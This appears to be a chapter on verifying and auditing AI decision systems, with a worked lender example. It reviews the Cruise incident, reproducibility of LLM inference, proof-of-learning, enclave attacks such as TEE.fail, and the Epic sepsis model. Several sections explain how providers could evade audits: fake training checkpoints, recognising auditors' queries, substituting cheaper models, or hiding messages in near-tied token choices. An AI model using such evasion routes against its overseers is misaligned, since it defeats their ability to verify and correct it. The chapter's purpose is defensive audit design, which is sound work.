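On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car struck her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet. It was Cruise's most serious collision. The company had video of it within hours, and many employees understood what the video showed.

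Cruise representatives met several regulators and city officials the next day. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said in its suspension order that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report, which Cruise published in January 2024, gave a different account of the meetings. Cruise had intended to play the full video, but poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly. Its staff did not mention the dragging, preferring to let the video "speak for itself". More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to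 regulators, and did not conclude that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

Cruise's own law firm was not an independent judge of the company's motives, and later proceedings went further than the firm had. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to settle a California Public Utilities Commission case alleging that it had misled the commission by omission. It also agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator because its written crash reports had left out the dragging. In November 2024, under an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine.

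Proof of integrity would not have changed this, because nobody altered the video. A rule requiring the company to send the regulators the complete file and its hash within a day, rather than show it on a video call, would have protected them better, though someone would still have had to watch the whole video.

### Who should hold the record

In both cases, the company whose product had hit someone controlled the best evidence. Other custodians have different reasons to hide things, and different costs:

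| Custodian | What it could hide | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Faults in its own product, across all its customers | Little extra, as it often collects the data already; investigators depend on its cooperation |
| Deployer | Its own settings, overrides and mistakes | Modest storage and some staff time |
| Regulator | Warnings it received and ignored | Public money and technical staff; one break-in could expose many firms' records |
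| Independent third party | Gaps that would embarrass the client paying its fees | A fee, and another copy of personal data to protect |

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* suggests a ledger run by a neutral party when several organisations contribute to a system. A provider could publish only a signed pointer to an entry in its own log, with the model version and a few hashes, and keep the content private. An auditor could then confirm that the entry exists and ask for it. But the pointer is useless if the provider has lost the entry or refuses to produce it.

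The lender can combine custodians by keeping the working log, which its staff need every day, and sending an outside archive the top hash each night and an encrypted copy of the entries each month. The ombudsman holds the keys. The archive can't read the entries, the ombudsman can't read them without asking the archive for the file, and the lender can't prevent the two from cooperating. Most of the cost is in the contract and managing the keys. If each month has its own key, the ombudsman can destroy that key to make the month's entries unreadable when their five years are up. Somebody should open an old file once a year to check that the keys still work.

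## Rerunning a past decision or a past training run

Hashes held by outsiders can show that nobody has altered the refused applicant's log entry since March 2024, but not that the credit model produced the estimate in it. To check that, the ombudsman's investigator can rerun version 4.2 on the inputs in the entry and compare the result with the logged 31%.

A rerun tests more of a record at once than any other check. If the invented lender's staff had logged the wrong model version, left out an input or later typed in a more convenient estimate, the rerun's result would probably differ from the logged one. A forger could still pass this check by running the model on false inputs and logging the result, so the investigator also needs the outside hash.

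### What to keep for a rerun

The list is much longer for a language model than for a small credit model. Here the lender uses a language model to draft its refusal letters:

| Item | Credit model | Language model for letters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Version 4.2 | The exact weights, in the number format used to run them |
| Code | Software that prepares the inputs, including the missing-data rule | Serving software and all its libraries |
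| Configuration | Cut-off of 25% | Settings for length and randomness; how many chips shared the model |
| Prompt | None | Every instruction, word for word |
| Retrieved documents | Credit-bureau data as received | Any policy or file the model looked up |
| Random seed | None | The seed for each letter |
| Hardware | Rarely matters | Type of chip; number of requests processed together |

A rerun needs the same retrieved documents as the original run, which are easy to forget. If the language model looked up the lender's policy page in March 2024 and someone has since rewritten the page, a rerun that looks it up again will use different text. When rerunning an agent, the investigator should supply the recorded tool results instead of calling the tools again, since a second call might send a second email.

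A stored decision tree returns the same answer on any machine because it only compares inputs with fixed thresholds. The software that prepares the inputs still has to stay the same, or a debt-to-income ratio could round to the other side of a threshold. The points model described earlier adds small whole numbers, and computers do this exactly. A linear model with fractional weights may produce scores that differ in the last digits between machines, but this could change the decision only for an applicant almost exactly at the cut-off. Results from large neural networks are harder to reproduce, especially when a server handles many requests at once.

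### Why the same request can get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To score the possible next tokens, it adds up long lists of numbers, usually on graphics processors (GPUs) and often in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show how this magnifies the rounding errors described earlier, using a sum of three numbers: 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078, so the computer has to round anything in between:

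- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1 + 0.0027, which rounds down to 1, because the first addition had already rounded to 1.

In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result for these numbers.

The order of addition depends partly on how busy the server is, because servers process requests in batches. When a batch is large, each GPU core can compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts at the end. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified this effect of batch size as the main reason identical requests get different answers. The company's researchers also repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result every time, which is evidence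 against the common explanation that the unpredictable timing of parallel processors is to blame.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested whether rerunning a model on unmodified serving software gives identical results. With the same type of GPU, software, number format and batch size, the results were identical to the last bit, even on different physical cards. Adding other requests to the batch often changed the results, but what those requests contained made no difference. Results varied randomly only for some models with compressed weights, where the software added partial sums in whatever order the processor finished them.

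A tiny difference can change a token when two candidates are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The model was set to pick the most likely token, so the two runs chose different words. Each later token depends on the text before it, so the two answers can diverge from there.

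### How much the answers vary

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion parameters, set to always choose the most likely token. The lab got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

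The company then replaced the relevant GPU programs with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these programs, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some optimisation.

Different wording would matter little to an auditor if the substance stayed the same, but sometimes it doesn't. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. A reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, varied the most:

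| Number format | Standard deviation of accuracy on a mathematics contest | Standard deviation of answer length |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 percentage points | 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 (16 bits, more digits than BF16) | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens |
| FP32 | 0 | 0 |

The contest had only 30 problems, so nine points is about three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 varied by only about one point. FP32 left a little variation even on the larger set, so it makes a rerun much more likely to match but doesn't guarantee it. FP32 also takes more memory and computing time. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32.

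### Repeatable answers in practice

In early 2026, making answers repeatable could still greatly reduce a server's output. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needed a repeatable answer could force its whole batch through slower programs and cut output by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant programs cut output by up to 74%.

The slowdown has since shrunk. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed that many fast GPU programs are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the server switches between programs as the batch changes. Their system fixes which programs the server will use before it starts. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, while the repeatable modes built into two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. A lender using such a system would have to store the fixed choices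 with the model, since different choices could give different answers.

A setting called "deterministic" is weak evidence by itself that a rerun will match the original. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang by varying the batch size, the way the server split up a prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. Three of four configurations passed every test with one small Llama model, but all four failed some comparisons in every category with a small Gemma model. To save time, an auditor may feed in a finished answer all at once instead of generating it again token by token. In one SGLang configuration, the results of these two methods matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons. Qin and colleagues built an alternative with a formal proof of repeatability, which passed all 5,488 comparisons but runs more slowly than ordinary serving.

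Cankaya leaves the server unchanged and records what determined the order of addition: the type of GPU, the weights, the way the model was divided among chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size keeps changing, and recording it takes one whole number per step (more if the server reads some prompts while it writes other answers). The auditor doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU on an ordinary processor, and it exactly reproduced the internal values of a model with four billion parameters. That would help an investigator in 2029 who can no longer find a GPU from 2024. The program is slow, so it is better suited to checking a random sample of answers than all of them. As with the test prompts discussed earlier, a few thousand answers would very probably be enough to expose a provider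 that misreported one in 1,000.

### Checking an answer within a tolerance

Without those details, an auditor can ask whether an answer is close enough to what the model should have produced. In the method of Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, the provider and the auditor use the same random seed. The serving software chooses each token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total, so the same seed gives the same noise. The auditor recomputes the totals and measures

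difference = highest total − total of the token the provider reported

Suppose "therefore" gets the auditor's highest total, 12.31, but the provider reported "so", which gets 12.30. Rounding could easily explain a difference of 0.01. If "so" got only 7.00 instead, the provider probably used a different model, seed or setting.

In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could distinguish almost perfectly between a full model and one with weights compressed to four bits to save money. Smaller deviations were harder to detect when honest providers used several types of GPU, because the auditor then had to allow larger differences.

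This method can catch a provider that regularly substitutes a cheaper model, but it can't settle a dispute about one word in one letter, because a single token provides too little evidence. Cankaya also objects that any tolerance leaves a dishonest provider some freedom, for instance to hide messages in its choice among near-tied tokens. An exact rerun removes that freedom, but allowing a tolerance works across different machines and requires fewer records.

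Both methods require the auditor to have the weights, which a provider may refuse to share. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that the provider instead prove cryptographically, for a sample of requests, how much its calculations differed from those of the full-precision model.

### Repeating a training run

The lender's table of links lists training run 112 as the source of version 4.2, with Loans v7 as the training data. If someone doubts this, the investigator can retrain the model with the same data, code and seed. This takes minutes for a small credit model, and if the software adds numbers in a fixed order, the new model file should have the same hash as the old one.

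Repeating a large language model's training run costs as much as the original and will normally produce slightly different weights. Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous step, so a rounding difference in one step affects all later steps.

Others can repeat a training run exactly if the developer plans for it. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can repeat any step exactly, even on a different make of chip. They fixed the order of the training data and the order of additions in every sum, and computed each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so they made all the other chips do the same.

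Donaghy and colleagues trained their model on 48 GPUs for about four weeks, which cost roughly five times as much as an optimised run would have. At the speeds they measured, one of those GPUs would need about 15 minutes to repeat a single step and more than two years to repeat them all, so they want many volunteers to check a few steps each. Their model does worse on standard tests than a similar model trained on ten times as much text, an amount they could not afford to train on.

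#### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues proposed a cheaper check in 2021, called proof-of-learning:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model so far, and records which data it used between checkpoints.
2. The verifier picks some of the intervals, favouring those in which the weights changed most.
3. For each one, the verifier starts from the saved checkpoint, repeats the training and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint.
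4. If the distance is small enough for rounding to explain, the interval passes.

Other researchers soon found ways to cheat. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes how a thief could fake proof of having trained a stolen model. The thief draws a straight line from random weights to the stolen ones and saves points along it as fake checkpoints. If the points are close enough together, every step falls within the verifier's tolerance. If the verifier checks only the largest steps, the thief can train honestly for a few large steps and fake the rest.

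*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) counters these attacks by rerunning randomly chosen intervals of training as well as suspicious ones. Because models partly memorise recent examples, it also tests whether each checkpoint fits the data it was supposedly just trained on better than it fits other data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that this defence had been tested only against single attacks, not combinations, and that nobody had yet made such checks practical for the largest models.

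*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) removes the need for a tolerance when rerunning fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. It repeated 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. To make this possible, each checkpoint must contain the trained weights, the running averages that the training method uses to size its updates, the state of the random number generator, and the position in the data and the learning-rate schedule.

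The developer has to commit to all the checkpoints before anyone draws the sample, or it could prepare only the steps it knew the verifier would check. *ReplayAudit* gives the chance that a sample of s steps out of N includes at least one of k false ones:

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps from N. If 10 of 200 steps are sampled, the chance of catching at least one false step is 5% when one step is false and about 41% when ten are. Sampling is therefore good at finding widespread cheating but will probably miss a single altered step, which is a problem if the alteration adds a hidden behaviour that needs only a few examples.

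Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of catching a false step by sampling more heavily from steps with unusual losses or updates. In two tests with altered learning rates, this cut audit time by 49% and 67%. When the developer had skipped updates instead, few of the false steps looked unusual, and the audit took 38% longer than with plain random sampling.

Saving every checkpoint of a long training run also takes a lot of storage. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer submits a hash of each round's checkpoints, the verifier then picks a sample of them, and the developer can delete the rest.

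### Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

A zero-knowledge proof can convince a verifier that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs, such as a model's weights. Proving a whole training run this way is still far too slow for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports in a comparison that a system called Kaizen needs 882 seconds to prove each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days to prove.

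In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer commits to the finished model's weights, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. Liang and colleagues estimate that each proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. They added up separately measured parts of the calculation rather than timing complete proofs. Such a proof could support a claim about the model's performance, but not a claim that the developer left certain data out of training.

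A developer can also prove part of the calculation behind a single answer. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divided one calculation by a model with 70 billion parameters into 163 pieces and proved five of them, two fixed and three random, in 21 minutes. Checking the proof took 46 seconds. If exactly one of the 161 pieces other than the fixed two were false, the chance of catching it would be 3 in 161, or about 2%. The method uses a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic. In a test, this version's first choice of token matched the original's only about 85% of the time, so a valid proof doesn't show that the customer's answer came from the original.

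Secure hardware is much faster. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which program it is running, which outsiders can then verify. Some recent Nvidia GPUs have a similar mode. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues found that this mode slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7% on Nvidia's H100, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. An enclave can also do the checking while ordinary GPUs do the main work. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes one such system, AFTUNE, which checks samples of fine-tuning and of the model's answers.

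The verifier has to trust the manufacturer and the physical protection of the chip. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server use equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves and forge the enclaves' signed statements. An AI provider has physical access to its own servers, so the attack weakens the evidence when an auditor distrusts the provider.

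### Retired models

Nobody can rerun a decision if the only copy of the model is gone. The lender can avoid this by storing each version of its credit model, which takes up a few megabytes, with all the software it needs. Old software tends to stop working on new machines, so someone should rerun a few old credit applications once a year to check that the stored versions still work.

The language model that drafts the letters belongs to another company. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models, users who value a particular model, and the possible welfare of the models themselves. The commitment doesn't entitle a customer or an ombudsman to a rerun, which would need the old serving software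 and settings as well as the weights.

OpenAI and Google publish retirement dates for models that customers use through their programming interfaces. A lender can learn from these dates how long it can use a model, but not whether the company will keep the weights afterwards. Some developers publish weights, as xAI did for Grok 2.5 in August 2025, so anyone can keep a copy. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

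A lender that expects to answer questions for five years could use a model with published weights, or ask its supplier for a contract that guarantees reruns for that long. Either way, it should keep every letter it sends. The text is enough to check whether the letter gave the applicant the right amount, and the lender needs a rerun only if someone disputes which model wrote it.

### When the rerun agrees, and when it doesn't

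A mismatch doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the record. Cankaya found that switching between two versions of Nvidia's software changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%. If the rerun of the applicant's case gives a different estimate, the investigator should rerun some undisputed applications from the same day. If those match their entries, the problem is probably in the applicant's entry. If none match, the lender has probably failed to restore the old system correctly.

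A match shows that the model would give this output for these inputs, but it doesn't show that the refusal was right. Qin and colleagues note that a system can be perfectly repeatable and still compute something other than what its designers intended. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk would have made the same mistake on every rerun.

A rerun also cannot show that the inputs were true. If the credit bureau had confused the applicant with another woman of the same name, version 4.2 would calculate the same 31% risk of default from the other woman's €6,000 of card debt every time. To find that error, the investigator has to compare the debt entry with a source outside the system, such as the applicant's own card statements.

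## Testing a requirement on data from use

A rerun checks one decision, but R2a and R2b are promises about many decisions. To judge whether they were kept, the ombudsman's investigator needs records of what happened to applications and loans. The proofs about the stored model described earlier can't replace these records.

### No violations in 300 cases

Suppose the invented lender's logs contain 300 applications that arrived during feed failures, and the system refused none of them automatically. R2a therefore held for those 300. The investigator may also want to know how often the system would break R2a in future failures. Finding no violations in 300 applications doesn't show that the rate is zero.

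If every application has the same chance p of a forbidden refusal, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. With p at 2%, such a clean record would occur only about 0.2% of the time, so 2% is hard to believe. With p at 0.5%, it would occur 22% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

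For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and that of 0.05 is close to −3, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and here it gives 3/300 = 1%.

Independence is doubtful for R2a, because applications that arrive during the same outage are subject to the same fault. If the 300 applications came from six outages, and the system handles each outage either entirely correctly or entirely wrongly, the lender has six independent observations instead of 300. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%. The calculation also assumes that future failures will resemble past ones.

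The 300 cases may also be the wrong ones. If the lender selected them by the feed status in its own log, it left out every failure that its software didn't recognise, such as an afternoon when the bureau sent zeros. The investigator should select cases using the bureau's outage record and the blank and zero fields in the log.

A single automatic refusal during an outage would show that the lender broke R2a, which allows none.

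### A difference between two groups

Suppose the lender also promised similar approval rates for two groups of applicants. If its log records each applicant's group, it can calculate both rates from all its decisions without sampling. Sampling matters when the lender doesn't have that information and someone has to ask applicants, or when an auditor has to read each file.

With n randomly chosen cases per group and approval rates of p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin of error for the difference is approximately

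margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

The margin is widest when both rates are 50%, which makes the expression under the root 0.5/n. For a margin of two percentage points,

n = 0.5 × (1.96/0.02)² ≈ 4,802

If both approval rates were near 80%, about 3,070 cases per group would be enough. Halving the margin to one point takes four times as many cases, which in the worst case means about 19,200 per group.

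A sample just large enough for a two-point margin of error is too small to detect a two-point gap reliably. If the true gap were exactly two points, a test with 4,802 cases per group would find a statistically significant difference only about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 9,800 cases per group.

Collecting enough data on small groups can take a long time. A group that makes up 2% of the lender's applicants submits 800 applications a month, so collecting 4,800 takes six months. A lender that retrains every quarter would have used at least two models by then, and the pooled result might not be accurate for any of them. An auditor can't fill the gap with complaint files, because people whose loans were approved seldom complain.

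### Outcomes that come late or never

R2b counts defaults among each month's loans over 12 months. The evidence on loans approved in March 2024 is complete only at the end of March 2025, and by then a lender that retrains quarterly has replaced the model four times. The lender can compare early signs, such as missed payments in the first few months, with those of older loans at the same age. This gives an earlier warning but works only if these signs still predict default. If the lender starts offering struggling borrowers a three-month payment holiday, for example, its early figures will improve even if just as many borrowers eventually default.

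Refused applicants present a harder problem, because the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. R2b covers only approved loans, so the lender can test it without them. But it can't tell from R2b whether its cut-off of 25% turns away thousands of people who would have paid. It has three ways to find out, and each has a cost:

- It can approve a small random sample of applicants just above the cut-off. If it approved 500 and 30% defaulted at an average loss of €6,000, it would lose €900,000, less the interest from the other 350. It would also have lent to 150 people who couldn't repay, and it would know the default rate only to within about four points.
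- It can ask the credit bureau how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. This is cheap, but it omits everyone who found no other lender, and the other loans may have had different terms.
- It can estimate the missing outcomes from approved borrowers with similar recorded inputs. This costs almost nothing. However, it assumes that the two groups differ in no way that the lender failed to record, which the lender can't check without lending to some of the people it refused.

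The random sample gives the strongest evidence. A lender could reasonably limit it to small loans, and should log which approvals were random.

### Drift, and an indicator for R2b

Drift is a change after release in the data a model receives or in how those data relate to outcomes. In the earlier example, the closure of a large employer changed the mix of applicants, and the lender could see this change as applications arrived.

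The relation between applicants' characteristics and their outcomes can also change while the mix of applicants stays the same. Suppose the self-employed share stays at one in five, but a recession raises their default rate from 8% to 12%. The overall rate becomes 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%, which breaks R2b. A lender that monitored only its applicants would not notice the change until the loans went bad. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that evidence of robustness can become outdated after deployment as the data, the model or the conditions of use change.

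UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, requires safety performance indicators, which *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes as a way to gather potential violations of safety claims. Each indicator belongs to a particular claim in the safety case, and if the indicator is breached, that claim is false. An ordinary performance figure, such as average braking time, can get worse without contradicting any of the developer's claims.

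*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends attaching indicators to assumptions as well as claims. For instance, a developer who assumes that a situation is rare can count how often it occurs. This can reveal dangerous situations that nobody thought of when writing the safety case.

For R2b, the indicator is the number of defaults so far among the loans approved in a given month, divided by the number of those loans. The risk officer updates it every week, and a breach occurs if it reaches 4% at any time in the first 12 months. Because the count of defaults can only rise, the officer can record a breach without waiting for the year to end. If the lender approved 20,000 loans that month, the 800th default within the 12 months is a breach.

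This invented table compares two months' loans, 20,000 in each:

| Months since approval | Defaults, older loans | Defaults, newer loans |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 60 |
| 6 | 190 | 290 |
| 8 | 360 | 560 |
| 10 | 520 | 810 (breach) |
| 12 | 640 | |

Almost no defaults can be counted before the fourth month, because the first payment is due after one month and, if missed, becomes a default 90 days later. By month six, the newer loans have about 1.5 times as many defaults as the older ones had at the same point. If that ratio holds, they will end the year at 640 × 290/190 ≈ 977 defaults, or 4.9%. This projection is a reason to review the cut-off at once, but only the count in month ten proves that the lender broke its promise.

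The lender also needs a second indicator, for R2b's condition that the self-employed share of approvals is no more than 30%.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of medical-record software, released a model to predict which hospital patients would develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses.

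Researchers at the University of Michigan compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them (about 7%). The main measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

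At an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Epic and the Michigan team had defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients.

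Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

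The point about the threshold is fair for the number of alerts, but a higher threshold would have missed more than 67% of cases. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, which doesn't depend on any one threshold. Later evidence supports the researchers. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 sets of results for the first version, including Michigan's, and found an average AUROC of 0.65. The individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below the range Epic had reported.

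Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses boosted trees and which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Three groups published tests of it in 2026:

- Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions at four health systems that had retrained the new one.
- Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored a retrained version under three definitions of sepsis.
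- Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without local retraining and calculated the AUROC in two ways.

| Source of the figure | Version | Hospital visits | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 1 | 227,091 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Epic | 2 | Three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 |
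| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 198,494 | 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | 31,951 | 0.86 per patient, 0.62 per prediction |

The new version did better than the old one at all four health systems, and this time the outside results roughly agreed with Epic's. False alarms remained common. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 were still using the old one.

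The choice of measure affected the results almost as much as the change of version. Dutta and colleagues' three results come from the same patients and the same scores. Tuttle and colleagues' higher figure uses each patient's highest score. For patients with sepsis, it includes only scores from the eight hours before onset, which leaves out earlier false alarms. Their lower figure is based on checking repeatedly whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse wants to know when an alert appears. The first method gave six false alerts for every true one, and the second gave 24. A lender could likewise change its default rate by counting payments that are 60 or 120 days late instead of 90.

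Using a model can also change the data people later use to judge it. Staff in Wong and colleagues' study saw the alerts and may have ordered more cultures and antibiotics as a result. Those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so an alert could have led to the orders that made it look correct. The other two groups avoided this by hiding the model's scores from staff. Wong and colleagues also note that their definition left out patients with sepsis who never received treatment, much as R2b leaves out applicants the lender refused.

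The sepsis model's patients also changed suddenly at the start of the pandemic. According to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the model's alerts jumped even though the hospitals had fewer patients. This doesn't prove that the model became less accurate, because cancelled operations left a sicker group of patients in the wards. But a hospital that had planned its staffing around the old number of alerts would have had to change its plan. Dutta and colleagues checked the accuracy of the model's second version every week for less than six months in 2024 and found no drift.

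### Auditing by queries alone

The Michigan researchers had their hospital's own records, but an outside auditor often has only query access. An auditor testing a lender's system, for example, can submit invented applications and see the decisions. If the lender is honest and its model stays fixed, 4,800 random queries per group are enough to measure a difference in approval rates to within two percentage points. A dishonest lender could pass the audit and then change the model.

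Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied how much an auditor can guarantee in that case. In their set-up, the company first tells the auditor what type of model it uses. The auditor then chooses queries, possibly based on earlier answers. Afterwards the company may switch to another model of the same type, but the new model must give the same answers to those queries because the auditor could repeat them. The auditor's guarantee depends on how far apart the approval gaps of two such models can be.

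For a type of model that can fit any data, they proved that

largest difference = 2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried)

Suppose the auditor has queried 10% of all possible male applicants and 10% of all possible female applicants. Those answers are fixed, but the company can still decide the other 90%. It could approve all the remaining men and none of the remaining women, or the reverse. The approval gaps in these two cases differ by 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, compared with a largest possible difference of 2 without any audit.

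The formula contains only the number of queries in each group, so it makes no difference which applicants the auditor picks, and no strategy can beat random sampling. Even random sampling achieves little here. If each group has 240,000 possible applicants, 4,800 queries in each group cover 2% of them and reduce the largest difference only from 2 to 1.96.

This is a worst case. If a lender approved every man and no woman, customers would soon complain and newspapers would report it. But the theorem shows that the queries alone rule out little.

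Godinot and colleagues then tested linear models, perceptrons (very simple neural networks), decision trees and boosted trees on three datasets of 395, 6,172 and 22,268 people. They tried 500 settings in all and measured each one's capacity, meaning how well it could fit random labels. The auditor queried 10% of each dataset. The company's room for manipulation grew with capacity. On the two larger datasets, the company had very little room with linear models and perceptrons. On the largest and smallest datasets, it had almost the maximum room with the highest-capacity tree-based models. Even simple models were hard to audit on the smallest dataset, because they could closely fit data on so few people.

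On the two larger datasets, the settings that predicted best were also easy to audit, so an honest company would probably choose an auditable model without trying to. But a dishonest company could choose the setting that was hardest to audit and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

This gives the lender another reason to prefer a linear model or a small tree if the accuracy is similar. The advantage holds only if the auditor can confirm the type of model. Otherwise the lender could be using any model, and the theorem applies in full. A lender with a more complex model can offer a different assurance by giving an outsider the model's hash before the audit. Rerunning later decisions would then show whether the lender had switched models.

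### What an auditor knows in advance

A company can also cheat during the audit by recognising the auditor's queries and answering them with a fairer model than the one its customers get. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, examined whether an auditor who already knows some of the right answers can detect this. To look fair, the company has to change some of its answers, and some of the changed answers will be wrong. An auditor with correctly labelled cases can count the errors and suspect cheating if there are more than an unmanipulated model would make.

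They proved that this fails if the company knows what the auditor will compare its answers with. The company can then choose answers that are both fair and accurate enough to pass. A well-known public dataset therefore gives an auditor no protection against this kind of cheating, so the auditor has to collect labelled cases and keep them secret.

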